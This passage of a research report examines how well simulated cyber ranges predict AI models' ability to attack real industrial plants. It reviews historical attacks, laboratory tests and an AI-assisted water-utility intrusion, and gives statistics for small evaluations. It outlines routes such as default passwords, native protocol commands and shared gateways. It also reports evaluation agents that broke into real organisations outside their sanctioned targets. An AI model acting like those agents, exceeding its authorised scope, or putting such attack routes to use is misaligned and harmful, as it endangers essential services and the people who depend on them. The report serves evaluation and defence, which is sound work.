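P(overflow) = P(control of the P20) × P(overflow, once in control).

On a range with none of these obstacles, the second factor is close to 1, so the six overflows in ten runs on the P20 range are an estimate of the first factor. At a site with a working float switch, the second factor could be close to zero, however good the model is.

One fault can defeat more than one of the switch, the alarm and the operator, so multiplying their separate failure rates is not a reliable way to estimate the second factor. For example, if the alarm and the operator's display both take the level from the P20, a wrong level from the P20 will make both of them wrong.

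### How test environments model the process

Most simulated processes are built from small models of individual components. In Puys and colleagues' Python simulator, every valve, cooler or tank is a separate task on a shared clock. At each tick, a component calculates its outputs from its inputs, and other components then use those outputs. Builders can reuse the components in another simulated plant.

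A simulator like this leaves out anything that happens between updates. If a valve slams shut, a pressure wave can burst the pipe within a fraction of a second, but a simulator that updates ten times a second and calculates only flow will just show the flow dropping to zero. Puys and colleagues acknowledge that their platform does not yet handle fast control loops. Their interface boards also do not support the 4–20 milliamp current signals that many industrial sensors use, so some real equipment cannot be connected without an adapter.

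The standard chemical plant in their simulator is the Tennessee Eastman process, which engineers at Eastman Chemical published in 1993 as a problem for process control researchers. It models a reactor and the equipment around it, with 41 measurements and 12 variables that a controller can adjust. The parts affect each other, so a change to one valve can upset the process elsewhere an hour later. It is therefore a much better test of process knowledge than a single tank.

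The model shuts down when certain measurements, such as the reactor pressure, pass a limit. Researchers can therefore use it to test whether an attack would shut down the plant, but not whether a vessel would burst if the shutdown failed. People outside Eastman also can't easily compare the model with the original plant, because the engineers disguised the chemistry and operating conditions to protect company secrets.

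SWaT, a water treatment testbed at a university in Singapore, is a small working plant with six treatment stages, real PLCs and real water. Its operators have published recordings of normal operation and of attacks, so a modeller can check a simulation of SWaT against how the plant behaved. Passing that check doesn't make the simulation accurate for a town's waterworks, which has larger tanks and older valves and must supply customers.

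Checking a model against a working plant is harder. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues report that real-world datasets are scarce because they describe the operation of critical infrastructure. This scarcity leaves little public evidence of how far the process models in cyber ranges differ from real plants. Nobody can launch a new attack on a recording, either. It shows how the plant responded to past commands, and the modeller has to predict how it would respond to others.

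Even good plant data mostly cover normal operation. Suppose the waterworks' records show the level rising at 0.76 metres an hour when the model predicts 0.8. That 5% error is small, but the P20 has always kept the tank between 2 and 4 metres, so the records don't show what happens at 5. The real tank may have an overflow pipe at 4.8 metres that can carry away 100 cubic metres an hour. The surplus during the daytime attack is only 80, so the pipe would carry all of it to a drain and the building would stay dry. The simulator doesn't include the pipe, so it would report a flood.

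Attacks push processes into conditions where a model of the plant has been checked least. Engineers can reduce this problem by using drawings, commissioning tests and records of past faults, and asking the plant's staff what happened the last time a pump failed to stop.

### Attacks prepared for a particular plant

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, is the best-known example of malware designed for a specific plant. It targeted uranium enrichment at Natanz in Iran. It spread to many thousands of computers but interfered with controllers only where the equipment was arranged as its developers expected. It is widely believed to have damaged centrifuges at Natanz, while other factories with infected computers and Siemens controllers kept running normally.

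Stuxnet shows that preparation away from the target can carry over to a real plant, even when the goal is physical damage. But its developers evidently knew the plant in great detail, and they designed the malware for that one configuration. A range modelled on an invented waterworks does not give an AI model that kind of knowledge of a real one.

The 2016 attack on the Ukrainian grid is a less successful case. Intruders cut power to part of Kyiv using malware called CRASHOVERRIDE or Industroyer. Slowik (2018), in *Anatomy of an attack*, reconstructed the intrusion from logs and recovered files. The intruders were inside the company's office network by October at the latest, reached the control network in early December and caused the outage mid-month.

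The malware needed a separate component for each protocol used by the grid equipment. Two of the protocols it supported are common in Europe, but North American grid operators typically use a different one for the same purpose. Much of the preparation for the attack in Kyiv would therefore not have carried over to a North American city such as Chicago without new components. Slowik concluded that breaking into the network took no especially advanced skills, but that affecting industrial equipment generally requires some specialised knowledge.

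One component was supposed to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when the current becomes dangerous. Slowik called this component "effectively useless". Its developers put the bytes of the relays' network addresses in the wrong order, so the messages went to the wrong addresses.

Dragos, where Slowik worked, believes the intruders meant the outage as only the first step toward causing physical damage. According to SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage*, they also reached fewer control systems than they had intended. Power returned after just over an hour. Dragos thought the outage could have lasted months if the attack had succeeded in damaging equipment, but said other safeguards in the grid might have prevented this.

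The relay component's failure is weak evidence that grids are hard to damage, because a single trial against a real relay would have exposed the mistake and another attacker might not make it. It is stronger evidence that testing matters. A component can target a real flaw and still fail at the site because of a small error elsewhere. This is one reason to doubt that a long attack will work even if each part looks right on paper.

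In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia reached the safety controllers using malware known as TRITON. The controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down safely, and investigators discovered the intrusion while examining the shutdown.

TRITON might have scored as a success on a range that awards a point for taking over the safety controller. At the plant, the safety system tripped, which immediately stopped production and also exposed the intruders. But the trip doesn't prove that the system would have stopped a more careful attack, because the intruders had changed the equipment meant to protect the plant and appear to have caused the trip by accident. A range meant to test this kind of attack needs safety controllers that can trip because of internal conditions, including those caused by an attacker's mistake.

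### Outages from ordinary commands

These cases could suggest that an attacker must understand a process in detail before they can affect it. Several outages are evidence against that.

In 2015, a year before CRASHOVERRIDE, intruders caused power cuts of up to six hours in Ukraine. According to Slowik, no attack on a power grid before 2016 had used malware to produce the final effect on the equipment. The 2015 intruders used less specialised software than those in 2016 but caused a longer outage. Even the 2016 malware relied largely on legitimate instructions, such as opening a circuit breaker, which the equipment was designed to carry out. According to *crashoverride malware* (2017), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the malware sent valid commands to field controllers.

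In January 2024, attackers used malware called FrostyGoop against a heating company in Lviv, Ukraine. It sent commands over Modbus, a common industrial protocol that lacks strong security features. Disrupting the controllers, without bursting a boiler, was enough to cut heating to more than 600 apartment buildings for about two days in freezing weather.

The December 2025 attacks in Poland allow an unusually good comparison because what appears to be the same attacker struck very different sites on the same day. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, one of the country's national incident response teams, describes most of them.

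An attacker disabled the controllers that at least 30 wind and solar farms used to communicate with the companies that run the distribution grid. The companies lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the turbines and panels kept generating electricity because generation did not depend on those controllers. CERT Polska judged that the attacker had enough access to risk interrupting generation too. Even if all 30 sites had stopped, the Polish grid would have remained stable.

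Some of the attack on the farms also worked across firmware versions. The attacker disabled many controllers with corrupted firmware labeled as a version that none of the farms used. Disabling a device requires a much less exact match between the attack and the device than controlling it precisely does, so a range score for precise control may underestimate how easily a model could disable equipment.

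At a heat and power plant that serves nearly half a million customers, the attacker tried to destroy data across the company's network. Security software on the machines detected and blocked the attempt, even though the attacker had held privileged accounts there for some time. On a range without defenders, the same attempt would probably have succeeded.

CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that the attacker stopped Siemens PLCs from three product lines at a heat and power plant that supplies about 50,000 people. A steam turbine and the plant's process water treatment system shut down, which interrupted the combined production of heat and electricity. The attacker caused this without writing a new control program or finding a setting that would damage the turbine.

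Default passwords and a badly configured private mobile network helped the attacker get in. The attacker explored the plant's network for about a week before the attack. This exploration was incomplete, which is most likely why attempts to connect to one make of motor drive failed, but the attacker still had enough information to stop the turbine.

The operators reset the controllers and reloaded the control programs from backups, so the outage was short and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. They had not recognised the attack. Maintenance was under way at the plant, and the company first assumed that a contractor's engineers had made a mistake. Operators who know how to restart the process and have working backups can therefore limit the physical effect of an attack they haven't detected. However, the attacker was still in the network when recovery began, and a more persistent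 attacker might have stopped the controllers again.

In Poland, the number of compromised devices was a poor guide to the physical effect. Attacks on dozens of controllers at 30 farms did not stop generation, whereas attacks on a few PLCs at one plant stopped a turbine. The effect depended on whether the process could keep running without the controller.

These incidents support the opposing case about outages, but not about physical damage. An attacker who can stop a controller may need only a rough idea of what it does to cause an outage. To break a turbine or make a reactor unsafe, they usually have to get past protection designed to prevent it, which requires knowing far more about the plant. An outage becomes serious only if something else goes wrong, such as missing backups or freezing weather.

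### Getting process knowledge from the controller

An attacker may also be able to learn about a process after breaking in. The control program in a PLC has to describe part of the process to control it. In the waterworks, the P20's program contains the number of the input that measures the level, the output that starts the pump, and the limits of 2 and 4 metres.

Keliris and Maniatakos (2018) built *ICSREF*, a tool that recovers this kind of information automatically from programs made with CODESYS. Once researchers have worked out a platform's file format and typical functions, the tool can analyse each new program by itself. PLC compilers change the engineer's logic relatively little, which makes the compiled program easier to interpret than most office software. The team demonstrated the tool on a chemical-process testbed, where a smartphone prepared and launched an attack using no prior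 information about the process.

This weakens the argument that a plant is protected if attackers don't know what its signals mean. A general-purpose AI model might do something similar, and could combine the program with manuals, drawings and the labels on operator displays. But the result comes from one testbed, and a control program contains only what its engineer put in it. The P20's program would show the 4-metre limit, but not the float switch, the overflow pipe or the operator who checks the tank every morning.

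Range builders should decide how much to tell the agent about what a device's values represent. If the simulated PLC labels its values "tank level" and "pump command", the agent doesn't have to work this out. A few runs with the labels removed would show how much they helped. The hint levels in AgentCyberRange allow a similar comparison.

### The physical claims a range can support

"The model caused a physical effect" could mean anything from switching on a motor to leaving a town without water. Each stronger claim needs more of the plant in the test:

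| Claim | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| The model can switch the pump on and off | A real or well-checked PLC, and the pump's local settings |
| The model can stop the process | Also an accurate account of which equipment depends on the PLC |
| The outage would last for hours | Also operators, backups and spare controllers |
| Customers would lose their water | Also storage, demand and other sources of supply |
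| Equipment would break | Interlocks, safety systems and a process model checked under abnormal conditions |

A software range can give reasonable evidence for the first claim, and for the second if its builders have checked the dependencies with the plant's engineers. It gives much weaker evidence for the others because most runs end when the scorer detects the intended effect. In Poland, whether the interruption was short or serious depended on what the operators did next.

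Evaluators can learn more from a range by running two separate tests. In one set of runs, the model has to gain control of the P20. In another, it starts with control and has to affect the process, with the float switch and alarms in place. A model that succeeds only at the first can attack controllers but may not understand waterworks, or the protection may be too good. Repeating the second set without the float switch would help show which explanation is right.

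The scorer should also record safety trips separately. If the model tries to cause an overflow and the safety system shuts the pump down, the model has failed at its objective but has still stopped the water supply. A single pass-or-fail score would either hide that outage or misreport it as an overflow.

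## Comparing range results with tests on real equipment and with intrusions

Even a careful software range does not settle what would happen on real equipment. By 2026, AI models had worked against physical control equipment in at least two American laboratories, and an intruder had used Claude inside the network of a working water utility. These cases replace parts of the simulation with real systems. But the models, the targets and the amount of human help also differed, so the hardware is only one possible reason why one of these results might disagree with a range score.

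### Real controllers in a laboratory plant

Booz Allen ran its tests on an isolated laboratory plant in Virginia and published the results on 6 October 2026. Help Net Security describes hundreds of office and industrial devices, arranged in network zones like those of a working factory, with real controllers, a SCADA platform, a motor drive and a robotic arm. According to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026), the equipment came from several manufacturers, so the laboratory is a better sample of industrial devices than a single emulated P20.

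The firm used two models from leading developers and declined to name them. Its operators told the models which parts of the network they could attack and gave them general directions, but no source code, engineering documents or advice on industrial equipment. The models needed a person's approval before every exploit and every action that could have a physical effect.

The models met all eight objectives. The fastest reported intrusion took just over 16 minutes from the perimeter breach to the model's first actions in the control zone. In another test, a model took a few minutes to find the robotic arm, gain administrator rights, work out the arm's movement limits and move it.

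GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, more than fifty times as long as that 16-minute run. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the shorter one is for a single run that starts at the perimeter breach and the longer one is a median for reaching a different goal. But part of the gap is probably due to the targets, since default passwords worked on some of Booz Allen's equipment, whereas AISI had deliberately hardened Zero Energy. A laboratory with real controllers can therefore be easier to attack than a purely simulated office network.

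Firewalls, network separation and security software delayed or blocked some actions, although the models often found another method or route. One controller at first rejected a stop command, and a local setting blocked a motor start. Neither outlet explains why the controller rejected the command. Many PLCs have a switch on the front that determines which remote commands they accept, and an imitation of the protocol would accept every command unless its builders had copied that behaviour. Builders can easily leave such rejections out of an emulated device because they may never have seen one.

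In the SCADA test, a model first changed the wrong version of the operator display. When the screens did not change, it found the version in use and took over the control room display. It also found that one gateway already had authenticated connections to 14 industrial devices, including every PLC it had identified. A small range with a single PLC has no shared connection like that to find, so tests on it may miss one of the quickest ways to affect a whole plant.

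According to its output, the model could send commands to the controllers and show operators false information at the same time. Eurasia Review's opinion piece *The Factory Is Still Running* rightly notes that the model inferred this ability. Booz Allen did not show the model deceiving an operator with false process readings.

The approvals make it difficult to judge how autonomous the models were. If people approved every request, the models would probably have met the same objectives alone, only faster. Any refusal, though, would have given the model a hint and might have stopped it from breaking something. Forescout's destroyed PLC shows how much a single bad action can matter on real hardware. Neither outlet reports how many requests people refused or how many attempts each objective took.

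Booz Allen calls its results preliminary and says the consequences at a real site would depend on the site's architecture, equipment and mechanical safeguards, and on the attacker's access.

### Native commands carry over more easily than firmware exploits

Once Booz Allen's models reached the industrial devices, they mostly used the devices' own protocols and default passwords. Such attacks don't depend on the processor or firmware details, so the results are more likely to hold on other equipment.

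How far this kind of attack carries over therefore depends on how owners have set up their equipment. Suppose a utility has 40 controllers, of which 25 accept commands without a login, 5 require a login but still have the default password, and 10 have neither weakness. The methods from the laboratory might work on up to 30 of them, though front-panel switches and other obstacles could lower that number. An engineer could count the controllers in each group by checking their settings, without running an AI model.

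A range built from simple protocol imitations might predict fairly well whether such commands work, but not whether anyone would notice them. Booz Allen found that its agents became harder to notice when they used native protocols and existing trusted connections.

The laboratory results provide much less evidence about firmware exploitation. To take over the P20 through a memory error, a model has to find the bug in the manufacturer's code, work out how it affects memory and write an exploit that works on that particular device. Sending a valid stop command requires none of this. Help Net Security reports that the models produced working exploits but does not say how many, if any, attacked a controller's firmware.

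Forescout's work with the two WAGO PLCs, in which an expert had to help Claude, is better evidence on that point. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the researchers saw significant hurdles to repeating such an attack without human guidance. But a model's weakness at firmware exploitation is little reassurance to a plant owner if the plant's controllers accept commands from anyone who can reach them.

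### A physical water plant and a known attack

PNNL used Claude on its scale model of a water treatment plant. Unlike Booz Allen's models, PNNL's agent, ALOHA, rebuilds an attack from a person's written description so that defenders can run it, strengthen their systems and run it again. PNNL's *Generative AI Speeds up Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) reports that rebuilding an attack with more than 100 steps took three hours instead of the usual weeks.

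Accounts differ on what the three hours cover. PNNL's news release refers to defending against the attack, while Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* refers to reconstructing it. AFCEA, an association for military and government communications, writes that ALOHA completed the attack sequences in that time. Reconstruction fits the tool's purpose best. The figure of weeks is PNNL's estimate, and nobody seems to have timed a human team on the same attack.

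AFCEA also gives the example of the Conti ransomware gang's leaked manual, which is 30 to 40 pages long. A person needed 20 to 30 days to turn it into working attack steps, and ALOHA needed about an hour. But the gang had already worked out what to do, so ALOHA had more help than even the most generous hints in AgentCyberRange gave an agent. PNNL's researchers also supplied Claude with ready-made tools for common actions on a network. The speed is good evidence that a model can rebuild a known attack, but weak evidence that it could break into an unfamiliar plant without such help.

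Much of the target was physical. PNNL lists real pumps, valves, tanks, sensors and PLCs, and says the platform can reproduce conditions such as a tank overflow. Two treatment stages are imitated, with air in place of ozone and LEDs in place of the ultraviolet lamps that disinfect the water. An attack that stopped a pump would therefore change the flow of water, but an attack on the disinfection would only switch off LEDs.

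Neither PNNL nor Anthropic reports that ALOHA stopped a pump or overfilled a tank. The only step that Anthropic describes in detail took place on Windows, where one of the ready-made tools failed and Claude switched to another known technique. Claude could have done the same on any office network. PNNL has not said how many steps involved a PLC, so the test adds little to what is known about attacks on controllers, even though it took place on a physical platform.

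The work also dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models.

### Planning from supplied information

Frenos tested ten models and used no physical equipment. Its 16,980 tests provide less evidence about attacks than the total suggests, because 13,884 of them (82%) required only a single decision. Yeni Şafak reports that another 2,520 required a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs. The success rate of roughly 90% comes from the complete plans.

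Key4biz's *L’AI pronta ad elaborare piani di attacco a reti elettriche e idriche* reports that Frenos told each model about the target, the access it already had, the actions it could take and the goal. The researchers then checked whether the model's plan would have reached the goal in a simulation. For the invented waterworks, the equivalent would be telling the model that it controls an engineer's computer, that the computer can reach the P20 and that the goal is to stop the pump. The model would only have to put the available actions in an order that works.

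Some press reports also give a much lower range, from 17.9% to 31.9%, but it covers different models. Key4biz lists results for six frontier (most advanced) models. Three scored roughly 90%, and the other three scored 31.9%, 18.8% and 17.9%. Among the open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the best American one scored 5.2% and the best foreign one 36.2%.

Infobae's *Una investigación advierte que la IA puede planear ataques contra redes eléctricas* (2026) attributes the lower range to the three models that the researchers considered most advanced overall. If that is correct, a model's general ability is a poor predictor of its score on this test. Refusals could be one reason, because a model that declines to plan an attack also fails, but neither outlet reports refusals separately from bad plans.

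Frenos measures success by coverage, the share of attack paths on which a model succeeded at least once, and consistency, the share of all attempts that succeeded. If a model tries ten paths five times each and succeeds exactly once on each path, its coverage is 100% and its consistency is 20%. High coverage may be enough for an attacker who can test plans in an accurate simulator and discard the bad ones. Consistency matters more at a working plant, where the first bad plan may set off an alarm.

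### An attempt on a working water utility

At the water utility in Monterrey, nobody gave the model a description of the target. The intrusion was part of a campaign against several Mexican government organisations between December 2025 and February 2026. Gambit Security researchers recovered a large collection of files from the campaign, and Dragos' *AI in the Breach* is based on more than 350 of them, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written. Claude did most of the technical work, and OpenAI's GPT models processed the data it collected.

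After the attacker got into the utility's office network in January, they asked Claude to explore it. Claude found a server that connected the office to the industrial equipment, recognised its importance without any background on industrial systems and chose it as a target. Claude's attempts to log in failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker breached the control systems. Dragos believes the attacker had not set out to reach such systems and saw no sign that they knew much about them.

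The Monterrey case is good evidence that a model can identify a route from a real office network to industrial equipment, a skill similar to one that ranges test. But the attack ended at the gateway's login, so, like Mythos Preview's early failures on Cooling Tower, it provides no evidence about how the model would have handled a controller.

The contrast with Booz Allen's laboratory may be due mostly to passwords rather than to the models. Default passwords gave Booz Allen's models access to equipment, while Claude did not find the right password in Monterrey. An administrator could have made that difference in a few minutes by changing a default password.

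One intrusion also cannot provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts there were. This one became public because researchers recovered the attacker's files, and others may have left no such record. Dragos wrote that its investigations had not found attackers using AI to compromise and disrupt plants autonomously. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, a notice to water utilities, similarly describes AI-enabled attacks as not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated. Both judgements are about what attackers had done, which may be well short of what the newest models could do.

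Other intrusions in 2026 had physical effects, but there is little public evidence that AI played a part in them. Attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states over about six months, causing floods and loss of pressure. They also disabled a British gas-turbine plant for four days. Help Net Security wrote that nobody had publicly attributed these incidents to AI. However, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions an attack on US water systems that involved an apparently AI-generated exploitation script. The two reports may concern different incidents, and even if they don't, such a script would not show that AI chose the target or ran the attack.

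The most destructive case was at an Israeli food producer, where an intruder misused the valve controls of a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors. Help Net Security reported it, citing a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty industrial incidents in the second quarter of 2026. The intruder evidently knew something about refrigeration. The public record doesn't show whether a model that does well on a range could have supplied the same knowledge.

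### Evaluation agents in real organisations

In several cases in 2026, AI agents reached real organisations while evaluators were testing them:

- An OpenAI agent broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, as Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* reported.
- Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations, three organisations in all, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026).
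- In AISI's tests, the agents' unsanctioned actions against outsiders occurred in 10 of the 122 runs, with no evidence of real-world harm, according to Liu and Gold (2026), in *AI agents fake identities, target real people in new security incident*.
- Models under test for Meta also attacked systems belonging to real organisations, as The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) reported.

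The successful break-ins are evidence that skills from practice networks can transfer to real IT systems, including ones that no evaluator had weakened. None of these reports describes an attack on industrial equipment. The evaluators had asked the models to attack fictional targets, not real companies, so three incidents in 141,006 runs is not a success rate.

### What the testers sell

Most of this evidence comes from organisations with something to gain from it. Booz Allen advertises industrial security services in *OT Cybersecurity for Business*. In September 2026, a month before it published the plant tests, it also launched a product that leads AI attackers away from valuable systems, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Booz Allen*.

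According to the product directory CyberSecTools, Frenos sells simulated attacks on digital copies of industrial networks, so it benefits if customers accept that attack paths found in a simulation are a good guide to those in their plants. Dragos also sells industrial security products and services. Anthropic provided the model for PNNL's work and presented the result as an example of how AI can help defenders. PNNL funded the research itself and has no obvious product to sell, but it built ALOHA and has an interest in its success.

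Commercial interest is more likely to affect which tests a company publishes and how it describes them than to make the numbers false. Booz Allen chose both the objectives and the plant, and no independent team appears to have repeated the tests. Dragos says on its download page that in the Mexican case an AI "autonomously identified, assessed, and targeted industrial control systems". It gives a more reliable account in its blog post, where it says that the login attempts failed and that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems.

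Details that don't help a company's sales deserve extra weight. Booz Allen had little commercial reason to mention the motor that wouldn't start, and Dragos could have left out its remarks about hype.

### The evidence side by side

The table includes Cooling Tower for comparison with the physical tests and the intrusion.

| Evidence | Real hardware | Defenders | Autonomy | Outcome | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
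| Cooling Tower | None | None | Agent worked alone | Best model finished 3 of 10 runs | One simulated plant |
| Booz Allen | Controllers, motor drive, robotic arm | Firewalls and security software; no response team reported | People approved exploits and physical actions | All eight objectives met | One laboratory |
| PNNL | PLCs, pumps, valves, tanks and sensors | Defenders strengthen the system between attacks | People supplied the attack description and tools | Over 100 steps in three hours; no physical effect reported | One scale model |
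| Frenos | None | None reported | Models planned from supplied information | Best three models succeeded in 89.5% to 92.9% of plans | Simulations only |
| Monterrey | A working utility | A password on the gateway; no response reported | An attacker directed Claude | Login failed, controllers not reached | One utility |

Only one row of the table covers a working plant, and in that case the attack never reached the controllers. Booz Allen's tests come closest to showing that AI models can affect real industrial equipment, but people approved the critical actions, and the testers had set up the plant themselves.

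The table can't show how real hardware changes a model's score. Booz Allen's models did better in the laboratory than Mythos Preview did on Cooling Tower, but the tests differed in their models, networks, objectives and human involvement, so this doesn't mean that real controllers are easier to attack than simulated ones.

In both Booz Allen's planned laboratory test and the real intrusion in Monterrey, models recognised important industrial equipment without expert guidance and relied mainly on familiar methods. This pattern is more likely to hold elsewhere than if it had appeared in only one of the two.

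### The same model on a range and on its physical counterpart

No published study appears to have tested the same model on both a simulated industrial range and the physical equipment that the range imitates. This comparison would provide the most direct evidence of whether range results transfer, and several organisations already have part of what they would need to run it.

AISI has published scores for named models on Cooling Tower, but none from a physical version. Booz Allen ranks 30 named models in its *Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), but it hasn't named the two models in its plant tests, so outsiders can't check how those two ranked. PNNL has a physical waterworks with real PLCs and lists capability evaluations among its uses. If PNNL built a software copy of the waterworks and ran the same agent on both, it would have the missing pair of scores, one from a simulation and one from real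 equipment.

Both sides of the comparison need the same model, scaffold, starting point and token budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on Cooling Tower and The Last Ones, found that performance kept rising with the amount of compute the models could use. If the agent had fewer tokens on the real equipment, its lower score could be mistaken for an effect of the hardware.

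The rules on human approval should match too. If people have to approve each physical action in the laboratory, they should approve the same actions on the range. Otherwise the scores might differ because a person stopped the model from making a mistake in one setting but not the other.

Time is harder to match because the simulated tank may fill in a minute if the builders have sped up the simulation, while the real one takes hours. During those hours the agent may use up its tokens checking the level, or lose its connection. The simplest solution is to run the simulation at normal speed for this comparison, though each run then takes longer.

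An intermediate set-up would help explain any difference. Evaluators could run the agent against the emulated P20 with a simulated tank, then against a physical P20 with the same simulated tank, and then against a physical P20 with a real tank. If the success rate falls when the physical P20 replaces the emulated one, the likely cause is the controller or its connection to the simulator. If it falls only when the real tank is added, the evaluators should look at the process model and the sensors.

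Some of the other gaps would take almost no effort to fill. Booz Allen could publish the names of its models, the number of attempts at each objective and the number of actions its staff refused. PNNL could count how many of the 100 steps involved a PLC. Both organisations probably already have this information in their logs.

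## Choosing how many devices, runs and sites to test

Ten runs against one controller in one laboratory cover only one device and one site. For conclusions about other controllers or plants, the sample size is one, no matter how many runs the evaluators add. A study meant to support claims about other equipment has to plan the numbers of devices, runs and sites separately.

### What ten runs can establish

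The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs. Its true success rate, which AISI would have approached over thousands of runs under the same conditions, could be well above or below 30%. The exact Clopper-Pearson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 65%. Intervals calculated this way contain the true rate about 95% of the time.

If a model fails all ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate still extends up to 31%. A model with a true success rate of 31% would fail ten runs in a row about one time in 40, so ten failures don't rule out a rate that high.

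Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which describes how averages behave in large samples. If all ten runs fail, for example, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on artificial results whose true rates they knew. Even with 100 results per test, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one, and consider the exact interval wider than necessary.

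| Result | Exact interval | Wilson interval | Simple formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 0% |
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | 11% to 60% | 2% to 58% |
| 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% | 31% to 83% | 30% to 90% |
| 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% | 76% to 100% | 100% to 100% |

The last row shows GPT-6.2 Astra's score on Zero Energy. Even 12 successes in 12 runs would not rule out a failure rate of one in five.

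Small samples also make it hard to compare models. AISI's two checkpoints of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 and 6 of 10 runs. If both had a true success rate of 45%, a gap of three or more successes would appear by chance in about a quarter of such comparisons. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 runs. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy cost $168, so 100 runs at that price would cost about $16,800, which a government institute could afford.

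### Repeated runs on one device do not sample devices

More runs on a device narrow the interval only for that device. Suppose a model makes ten runs against each of ten controllers and succeeds in 60 of the 100. It may have succeeded in about six runs on every controller, or in all ten runs on six controllers and none on the other four. In the second case, one run on each controller would have shown as much as ten.

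Statisticians measure this with the within-device correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs on the same device are no more alike than runs on different devices, and 1 if every run on a device gives the same result. With m runs per device, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1) × ρ.

Dividing the total number of runs by the design effect gives the number of independent observations that would be equally informative. With ten runs per device and an assumed correlation of 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 100 runs are worth about 16 independent observations. The same 100 runs would be worth more if the evaluators spread them over more controllers:

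| Devices | Runs on each | Equivalent independent observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Fewer than 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 | 63 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 |

Three runs on each of the ten controllers provide as much information as almost 14 independent observations. Adding more runs on the same controllers could never raise that to 17, since 10 / 0.6 = 16.7.

The value of 0.6 is only an illustration. An evaluator could estimate the real value from a pilot study with several devices, but not from runs on a single device, no matter how many.

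Ordinary language-model tests have the same problem when several questions concern one passage of text. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated the standard error, a measure of the uncertainty in an average score, with and without allowing for these groups of questions. The corrected figure was about three times the usual one on one reading test and 10% larger on another. Evaluators therefore have to calculate the correction from their own data. A free software library, *evalci* (2026), does this from a table of individual results, but the correction is unreliable when there are few groups. For small samples, Bowyer and colleagues prefer a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly.

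Controllers sold under different brands can also share software. If 12 of 20 models in a study run CODESYS, one flaw in its shared code could determine the result on all 12. Evaluators should therefore treat devices that share the attacked software as one group.

### How many devices and sites

Suppose an evaluator wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model succeeds against at least 90% of a utility's controllers. They draw controllers at random from the utility's equipment list and make one run against each. If the true rate were only 90%, the chance of n successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 29 (4.7%). The evaluator therefore needs 29 controllers if no run fails, or 46 in total if one does. To claim a rate of at least 50% with the same confidence, they need only five successes in a row.

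The calculation is valid only if the devices are chosen at random. A laboratory that buys cheap second-hand devices, or emulates whatever firmware will start, does not have a random sample of any operator's controllers. Twenty-nine successes on that collection would be good evidence about the model's range of skills, but the 90% figure would not apply to the utility.

A claim about plants in general requires tests at several plants. Booz Allen's models met eight objectives, but all in one laboratory with the same firewalls, passwords and staff. One success at one site gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 2.5% to 100% for the success rate across sites. Meeting eight objectives at that site doesn't narrow the interval much if a default password made several of them possible.

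Inspections can provide much of the information about sites without any attacks. Engineers could visit 30 randomly chosen waterworks and record how many have a hard-wired float switch, how many have a default password on the gateway and how many have someone on duty at night. These inspections would cost far less than 30 attack tests and would not put anyone's water supply at risk.

### Weighting by the installed base

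A range rarely contains the same mix of devices as the plants it represents. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) discusses the same problem using the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles that measures a treatment's effect in each age group. New York has an older population, so the average effect in Los Angeles would be wrong there. If the treatment affects people of the same age equally in both cities, researchers can estimate New York's average effect by weighting the effect in each age group by that group's share of New York's population.

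For controllers, device classes replace the age groups:

success in the installed base = sum over classes of (success in the class × the class's share of the installed base).

In an invented example, a model succeeds on 80% of Linux controllers and 20% of controllers with a real-time operating system. The range contains 90% Linux controllers, because their firmware is easier to emulate, so its overall score is

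0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

The utility's installed base contains only 30% Linux controllers, which gives an estimate of

0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38%.

The model is equally capable in both calculations. The range score is almost twice as high only because the range has so many of the controllers that are easier to attack.

If the evaluators had tested no real-time controllers, the success rate on them could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The Linux controllers would contribute 0.3 × 80% = 24 points to the overall rate and the real-time controllers between 0 and 70, so the evaluators could only report an overall rate between 24% and 94%. Testing more Linux controllers would not narrow that range.

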